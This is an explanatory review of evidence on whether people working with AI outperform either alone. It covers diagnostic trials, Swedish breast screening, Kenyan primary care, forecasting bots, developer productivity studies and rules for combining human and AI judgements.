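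Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which AI models scored below 70%, so there is probably less room for people to help on tasks that AI does well. Even on hard tasks, there can be little room for people to help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions that tested knowledge, reading and the detection of deception. The model scored 68.9% and the people 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so to match the model, a team would have to choose the correct answer in about 76% of the cases where exactly one of them was right. The best automatic combination of their answers scored 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone.

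### Whether participants had a chance to learn

People can't learn when to trust an AI system if nobody tells them whether it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review and found that only ten gave participants this information. A typical participant came for one session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases without learning the correct answers.

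| Average synergy (Hedges' g) | No feedback on answers | Feedback on answers |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations were associated with positive synergy only in studies where participants also learned the correct answers. A plausible reason is that a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can mislead people who can't find out it was wrong. With feedback, they can learn which explanations tend to accompany good advice. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

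The evidence is suggestive but thin. The +0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes in four studies, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero or below. The results are also only correlational, because no study varied whether participants got feedback. The studies that gave feedback may have had higher synergy for some other reason, such as an easier task. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

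In three studies with more detailed data, participants learned to follow a better AI more often when they had useful signals. That can bring the team closer to the AI's score but not above it. For synergy, people also have to learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

All the experiments took place in laboratories or online. Professionals who use the same system for years might do better if they learn how their cases turn out. Someone who reviews ten-year investments would be about as poorly informed as the participants who got no feedback.

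### Judging people on information they never had

Many experiments don't give participants enough information to make a good decision. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out a better one from the same information. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a 70% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake just because it stays dry.

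In their example experiment, people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be delayed. Participants lose 50 cents for each wrong decision. The researchers tell them that the AI is 80% accurate and give its "confidence" in each prediction, but not how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure means. Participants therefore have to guess the chance of a delay. If they follow a wrong prediction, it isn't clear that they relied on the AI too much.

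Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. Only seven clearly used the same scoring rule to reward and judge participants. In the others, participants may have been aiming for something different from what the researchers measured.

The pooled results stand despite this criticism, because the reason a team scored lower than the AI doesn't change its score. But the criticism does weaken the conclusion that people are inherently bad at using AI. Participants in the bird task, for example, were told that a 73% accurate system was 90% accurate. Anyone who believed this had good reason to trust the system more than their own judgement, even though they were more accurate.

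### Average accuracy and rare disasters

A team can have lower average accuracy than the AI alone and still be the better choice. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in a thousand diagnoses, two of them fatal, and that when doctors check its diagnoses, the team makes fifteen errors, none of them fatal. A three-way test that only counted errors would rank the AI above the team.

A referee who reviewed an early draft of the 2024 review argued, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes work because they worry about rare failures, which average performance doesn't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including people can make sense if they reduce rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average.

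The objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that people do prevent such errors, and most experiments are far too small to test whether they do. If 25 people judge 30 cases each, they make 750 judgements, so an error that the AI makes once in a thousand cases would come up less than once on average. Researchers would have to include such errors deliberately, then adjust the results for how rare they are in real work.

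### A checklist for a three-way test

An organisation that wants to run its own test, or judge somebody else's, can use these questions.

- **Did the same cases go to all three?** If the team gets easier cases than the AI, the comparison is worthless. The cases should also resemble the real work, and their correct answers should come from a source other than the AI or the people in the test.
- **Did chance decide who worked with the AI?** If people volunteer to use it, they may differ from those who don't. Nobody should judge the same case first alone and then with the AI, unless the real job works that way.
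- **Was it the same AI?** The version that works alone should have the same tools as the version that advises people. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AI could search the web on two sets of questions when it worked alone but not when it helped people.
- **Were they the right people?** The test should use the staff who will do the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online task platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did.
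- **Did they know enough?** They need to know how the organisation will score them, how common each outcome is and how accurate the AI really is on cases like these.
- **Could they learn?** They should have practice cases with the correct answers. Comparing early results with late ones then shows whether they are still improving.
- **Does the score reflect the cost of errors?** The organisation should decide before the test how much worse a missed fraud is than a false accusation, and should also count the time people spend.
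- **Where did the errors overlap?** *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly compared the accuracy of people and language models, and paid less attention to how their errors are distributed. A useful report gives the number of cases that only the people got right and only the AI got right, and how the team answered each kind.
- **Is the difference larger than chance would produce?** With a few dozen people, a gap of two or three percentage points may mean nothing. If people and AI score almost the same alone, the report should compare the team with each of them, because luck may have decided which came out ahead.
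- **Would another set-up give the same result?** Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, warn that the design of an experiment can itself bias people's decisions and change the measured effect. If the AI is wrong in a quarter of the test cases but only one in a hundred real ones, for instance, people may be far more alert during the test than they will be at work.
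- **Is the result still current?** Like the calculation of whether review pays, the test needs repeating after a major upgrade, because a new model can change the AI's score, the overlap and how people respond to its advice.

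## Results from trials with doctors, forecasters and software developers

Pooled averages mix expert work with tasks like judging hotel reviews and identifying birds. Trials of professionals working on difficult cases are closer to the jobs people expect to keep. Few of these trials compare humans alone, AI alone and the two together, though, and most used AI models much weaker than those of late 2026.

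### Doctors diagnosing written cases

In 2024 Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose patients from written descriptions. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The two-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the trial showed no clear augmentation, let alone synergy.

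These percentages are shares of the points on a marking scheme, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that physicians diagnosed 76% of patients correctly. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

One explanation for the tiny gain was that the physicians weren't good at prompting the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions that did much of the prompting for physicians. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six of the same vignettes in an hour. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered first, then pasted in the case with their answers and could revise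 them after reading the analysis. The system could also show where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians without AI. No group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI's advice. Their later improvement may be partly due to taking a second look at each case. The AI-first result doesn't have this problem because it compares two randomly assigned groups.

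The paper reports the AI's score without a physician as 90% in the abstract, an average of 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 90% appears to be the rounded median. The physicians' scores are averages, so 87% is the fair comparison. The scores of physicians who used the AI did not differ significantly from those of the AI alone. But the AI-alone figure comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

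Everett and colleagues credit the workflow for the improvement over the 2024 result, because both trials used the same vignettes and marking scheme and the AI alone did about equally well in both. This is plausible, but the participants also differed. About 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

The three-point difference between the AI-first and AI-second groups may be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. One possible reason is that the AI tended to repeat the diagnoses of physicians who answered first, which made it less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases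 and 3% of AI-first cases, even though it was instructed to ignore the physician's answers.

### Correct advice that doctors didn't take

The gap between doctors using AI and AI alone remained with a newer model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on complex kidney cases. The 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses per case. Forty-four worked without AI. The other 53 answered first, then saw suggestions GPT-5 had produced in advance and could revise their answers.

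| | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues | Bentegeac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with custom instructions | GPT-5 |
| Participants | 50 | 70 | 97 |
| What the score measures | Points on a marking scheme | Points on a marking scheme | Correct diagnosis in the top three |
| Without AI | 74% | 75% | 37.2% |
| With AI | 76% | 82% to 85% | 57.5% |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% | 77.1% |

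GPT-5 helped the participants a lot, but they still scored about 20 points below GPT-5 alone. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these (48%).

They rarely accepted bad advice. Only one of 69 answers that started out right became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 was also right, so the share of people misled when they saw a wrong suggestion was probably higher. Even so, the participants lost far more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

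The trial may overstate how much GPT-5 would help in practice, because the group without AI had no reference sources to use instead. The AI group scored 25.4% before seeing any suggestions, well below the 37.2% scored by the group without AI. This may be chance, or people may put less effort into a first answer when they know advice is coming. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

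Training may help doctors make better use of AI. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians in a lower-middle-income country first took a course on using AI. Those with AI scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. These two figures can't show how much of the gain came from the course.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on five cases about choosing tests and treatments. Mitchell (2025), in *Better Together*, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 made safer decisions but spent longer on each case. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the extra time they spent thinking.

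### What the pooled medical evidence adds

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies published up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Only ten peer-reviewed studies qualified, and each pooled result combined at most three of them.

Wang and colleagues could pool only two studies for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is wide enough to include both a large loss and a large gain in accuracy. Two studies that combined diagnosis and treatment into one score showed a statistically significant gain of 4.9 percentage points, but the expected range for a new study's result ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The AI made no clear difference to how long the work took.

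Language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates were about 26% to 36%. A note can be more complete and better organised and still contain a false statement about the patient. A reviewer who judges the note by how well it reads would miss the error, but checking each statement against the record uses up some of the time the AI saves.

In the studies with three arms, clinicians using AI did not consistently beat AI alone. This agrees with the general meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but ten small studies provide little additional evidence for its finding.

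### What written cases leave out

Before a doctor reads a vignette, someone has questioned and examined the patient and chosen the tests. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial took this work for granted. The AI-alone scores therefore measure how well the AI works from information a clinician has gathered and organised. These scores suggest that a doctor who only reviews the AI's reading of that information may add little, but they don't show that a clinic could manage without the doctor who examined the patient.

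Vignettes also usually lead to a single diagnosis, and they have fewer gaps and less irrelevant or contradictory information than real records. Language models may have a further advantage because their training text contains many cases in this format.

AI models seem to lose some of their lead in more realistic conditions. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat people in 33% of direct comparisons. The models won less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The review almost certainly includes many older models, so the 33% is probably too low for current ones, but written cases still differ from real patients even when the model is newer.

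Most studies also don't measure whether patients get better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Among 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning, only four measured patient outcomes. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 36 also reported how the AI did alone.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from real patients comes from narrower tasks, especially reading scans. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading.

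The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the system as Transpara 1.7.0, an image-reading program. Screening in the trial began in April 2021.

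Sánchez reports that AI support reduced readings by about 44% and increased the number of cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in the paper *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

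| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI-supported reading than with double reading, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and AusDoc's headline is too strong. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. It met that standard, so it was not much worse than double reading.

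The rise in sensitivity also needs some care. The calculation is:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The sensitivity of AI-supported reading is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Compared with double reading, the AI-supported group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra detections. Many of those cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. The trial measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

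The MASAI trial is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most women, at least by the measures available. Because at least one radiologist read every examination, the trial had no AI-alone arm and can't show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI. It also can't separate the benefit of using AI to choose which scans get two readers from the benefit of using it to point out suspicious areas.

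Researchers can test AI alone on real patients when the task is narrow enough. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. No specialist reread the images before the system gave its result. The system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, meeting the targets its developers had agreed with the US regulator.

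Sánchez also reports a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, in which an AI system pointed out possible growths while the doctor worked. Doctors using the system found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors working without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later got cancer.

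### Primary care in Kenya

Ordinary consultations were a harder test for language models. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The patients saw clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial randomly assigned 52 of the 103 officers to have help from GPT-4o.

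The AI read what the officer typed into the patient's record and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. It ran automatically, which avoided the previous year's problem of low use. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that staff at the same clinics used an AI tool in only 46.8% of consultations over three months in 2024.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups had different mixes of clinics and officers, and after adjusting for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjusted difference could be due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds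 to 8% higher odds.

Independent doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations gave better ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had AI. Several things may explain why patients did not measurably benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. Failures were so rare in both groups that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as halving the failure rate. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. The clinics also already had regular audits and feedback, so there may have been less to improve.

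Another possible reason is that officers often didn't follow good advice. The reviewers rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's response was clinically justified in only 28.4%. As in the kidney trial, much of the AI's potential benefit was lost after it had given a suitable answer.

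The trial had no AI-alone arm, and one probably wouldn't have worked, because the AI depended on an officer to examine the patient and record what mattered. The AI couldn't take into account a symptom that the officer missed or didn't type in.

### Professional forecasters and bots

Forecasting avoids some of the problems of written cases. Nobody knows the answers when forecasters make their predictions, so an AI can't have learned them in training, and researchers can later check the predictions against what happened. The questions are also about real events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

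The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the table, a score below zero means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
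| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professional forecasters were clearly ahead in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no steady improvement. The gap then almost disappeared, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest difference is far too small to tell which team is better.

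The spring comparison covered 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. The bots may have been ahead on numeric questions and behind on multiple-choice ones, but there were few of either. Independent developers built the leading bots, which can combine several models with automated news searches. The best of Metaculus's own simpler bots used GPT-5.1.

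The best professionals still had an advantage in the summer, taking the top four places when Wilson ranked professionals and bots individually. Their lead was smaller than in spring, when they took the top nine.

Other comparisons suggest that AI has caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville reports that a bot was leading the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but a year earlier he had argued that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

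None of these comparisons tested a mixed team of people and bots, so they can't show synergy. But there is a good mathematical reason to expect some. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose the professionals give an event a 60% chance and the bots give it 80%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
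|---|---|---|
| Professionals (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Bots (80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score of the average forecast (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Whatever the outcome, the average forecast scores better than the average of the two forecasts' scores. The improvement is always a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts, which here is 0.2² ÷ 4 = 0.01. If the two teams are equally accurate overall and sometimes disagree, averaging their forecasts would therefore beat both of them, without anyone having to decide which team to trust on each question.

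The size of the benefit depends on how often and how strongly the teams disagree, which can't be determined from the published scores. The benefit would disappear if the bots became much more accurate than the professionals, because including the professionals' forecasts would then make the average worse. Weaker bots already have a similar effect on the bots' combined forecast. In the summer, the ten best bots scored almost the same as the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

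### Experienced software developers

Developers can misjudge whether AI is helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers working on 246 tasks from their own projects. The research organisation METR ran the study between February and June 2025 and randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models of that time.

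Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, but they were clearly wrong to think AI had sped them up. An organisation that asks its staff whether AI saves time could make the same mistake.

The slowdown in METR's first study is out of date as a guide to current tools. METR began a second study in August 2025, when developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first study and 4% less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

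METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

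Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven of them would take nine and a half hours each, and the other three would take two hours each. If the developer submits only the first seven, the study measures a saving of 5%, although the saving across all ten tasks is 27.5%.

An outside analysis of METR's data supports this concern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. If the tasks developers held back were similar, METR's study missed some of the largest gains. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit.

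Time per task is also an incomplete measure. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code differed with and without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so it is hard to say how long the task took them. Neither study tested AI alone, so neither can show which tasks an agent could have finished without the developer.

Faster coding may not lead to more finished software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October report by Ars Technica on a study in which people couldn't review code fast enough to keep up with AI agents. The agents produced more code, but the time spent reviewing it offset the gain. The verification argument predicts this bottleneck, although a short summary of a news report is weak evidence.

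### Product developers at Procter & Gamble

Using AI can also be an alternative to adding a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own parts of the business. The experiment randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a generative AI system. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

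People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs working without it. The AI also seemed to supply some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used it.

This is a more realistic test than a vignette, because the problems were real and the best proposals went to senior managers. But independent evaluators scored only the written proposals, and a good proposal may still lead to a product that doesn't sell. One day is also too short to show what people lose when they stop working with colleagues, such as the chance to learn from them.

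The AI mainly improved the ideas and did little to help people choose the best ones. The researchers conclude that human judgement is still valuable for choosing ideas. Their results support only the narrower claim that access to AI didn't make people much better at choosing. The experiment didn't test AI alone, so it can't show whether the AI would have chosen better or worse than people did.

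## Dividing the work between people and AI

In most of these trials, people saw the AI's advice and then decided for themselves. For a single judgement, the person and the AI can instead answer separately and a rule can combine their answers, or each can do the part of the task it does better. Long projects need different arrangements, because nobody can approve every step when an agent takes thousands.

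### Deciding after seeing the AI's advice

Organisations like having an AI advise and a person decide because this fits easily into existing work, keeps one person in charge and lets that person use information the AI lacks. It goes wrong when the person relies on the advice too much or too little.

In 2023 Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues published an experiment with professional radiologists, who on average did no better with AI predictions than without them. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated it as new information, although much of it overlapped with what they had already seen. The researchers concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

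Counting shared information twice can reverse a decision. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient's wrist is broken. A shadow on the X-ray favours a fracture by 2 to 1, but the wrist isn't tender, which counts against a fracture by 3 to 1. Together the odds are 2 to 3, a 40% chance of a fracture. An AI that sees only the X-ray reports odds of 2 to 1 in favour, based on the same shadow. If the doctor treats this as new evidence and doubles the odds again, they become 4 to 3, a 57% chance, and the doctor diagnoses a fracture.

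Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model of when advice helps, using two quantities besides accuracy. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Trust is the weight the person puts on the AI's evidence. Someone who ignores the overlap completely decides by adding up:

total = person's evidence + trust × AI's evidence

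Evidence for "yes" counts as positive and evidence for "no" as negative, and the person goes with the sign of the total. For a person who is right 80% of the time alone, the model's formulas give these thresholds:

| Overlap | Trust | Advice makes the person worse | The team does best | The AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Full | Never | AI accuracy up to 86% | Above 86% |
| 50% | Half | Never | Up to 84% | Above 84% |
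| 90% | Full | AI accuracy below 77% | 77% to 81% | Above 81% |
| 90% | Half | Below 74% | 74% to 81% | Above 81% |

Low trust in AI protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know. But it also leads them to underuse a stronger AI's evidence, so the AI alone outperforms the team sooner. Kong and colleagues conclude that an organisation should withhold the AI's advice when the AI is too weak, show it in the middle range, and let the AI decide alone once it is strong enough. Their conclusion is based only on average accuracy, so it doesn't account for rare disasters or choices between values.

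The harm from double-counting is fairly small in this example. At 90% overlap and full trust, an AI that is right 67% of the time does the most harm, and it lowers the person's accuracy only from 80% to 79%. In the model, a person who ignores the overlap can do worse than they would alone or worse than the AI would alone, but never worse than both. MIT's press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), therefore overstates the result when it says that such a team will do worse than either would alone.

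Kong and colleagues tested the model on an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions. The workers scored 61% alone and 82% with AI. Those who used GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Those who used the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, about the same as Llama alone. On average, people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

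This is good evidence of undertrust but little evidence about double-counting, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. How to correct undertrust also depends on the AI. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right when the person and the AI disagreed. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, while the real workers followed it in 70%, and the rule raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

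Developers can also reduce the overlap by training an AI to supply what its users tend to miss. An interview from MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, proposes designing AI tools this way. It also proposes training people to combine pieces of evidence, which it describes as hard.

### Judging separately

If the person and the AI answer separately, neither can influence the other. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI tended to repeat the diagnoses of physicians who answered first.

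*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for yes-or-no questions. A person and an AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

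The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Final answer right with AI advice | Final answer right with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who get advice from an AI tend to stick with their first answer whether or not the AI is right, but a second person has no first answer to stick with. Per hundred cases, the second person gets about eight more correct answers when the AI is right and about four fewer when it is wrong.

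The comparison gives the two-person rule an advantage, because the rule needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and some of the gain may come from that extra person. The rule also lets through more of the AI's errors, which could make it the worse choice if those errors are rare but disastrous. It did badly on fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time, so a second opinion was little better than chance.

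One rule is to keep the AI's answer unless two people independently reject it. If each person is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. Two people who agree are therefore right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%, so the rule is more accurate than the AI alone until the AI's accuracy passes 94%. The threshold is lower where people and the AI make the same mistakes. An organisation can raise the threshold by reserving its best experts for the disagreements, which also makes good use of their time.

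### Pooling diagnoses from people and AI

Yes-or-no questions limit what pooling answers can do, because everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, while open-ended questions have many possible wrong answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues studied this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

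They first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease would count as the same diagnosis. Each diagnosis then earned points from every list that included it:

points = weight of the source ÷ position on its list

The researchers based the weights on past accuracy, giving all physicians the same weight and each AI model its own. They used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test them. Suppose a physician has a weight of 1 and an AI model 1.2. The physician ranks a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. The AI lists heart failure, a blood clot in the lung and pneumonia, in that order.

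| Diagnosis | Points from the doctor | Points from the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pneumonia | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The blood clot comes first because both sources consider it likely, even though the more heavily weighted AI preferred heart failure.

A group can be more accurate than any of its members if those who are wrong give different wrong answers. Suppose three diagnosticians are each right half the time, independently of each other. On a yes-or-no question, their majority vote is also right half the time. But if there are so many possible diagnoses that no two diagnosticians ever make the same mistake, any two who agree must be right, which happens half the time. When only one is right, all three disagree, and choosing an answer at random succeeds a third of the time. This raises the group's accuracy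 from 50% to 62.5%.

In the study, adding one physician's list of diagnoses improved the results of every AI model, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. A physician and a model were also less likely than two models to make the same mistake.

This is clearer evidence of synergy than most trials of AI advice provide, but the models are now old, and the best model gained least from adding a physician. The groups were also simulated. A real doctor would probably receive the pooled list as advice and could ignore it, as the radiologists ignored theirs. Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they measured an upper limit for clinical practice, partly because editors chose the cases for their teaching value.

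The pooling rule also restricts what one doctor can contribute. If the AI has more weight than the doctor, the doctor can move one of the AI's lower-ranked diagnoses to the top, but can't put a diagnosis there that the AI left out unless a second doctor agrees. This makes sense when the AI is usually better, but it could suppress the unusual insight that hospitals hope an expert will provide.

Voting helps less when people make the same errors. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average, and voting raised this to 70.5%. If their errors had been independent, voting would have raised it to 75.6%, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the possible gain. People who had AI help during the diagnosis made more varied errors and gained more from voting. So AI advice doesn't always make people think alike, but answering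 separately is still the safer way to keep their judgements independent.

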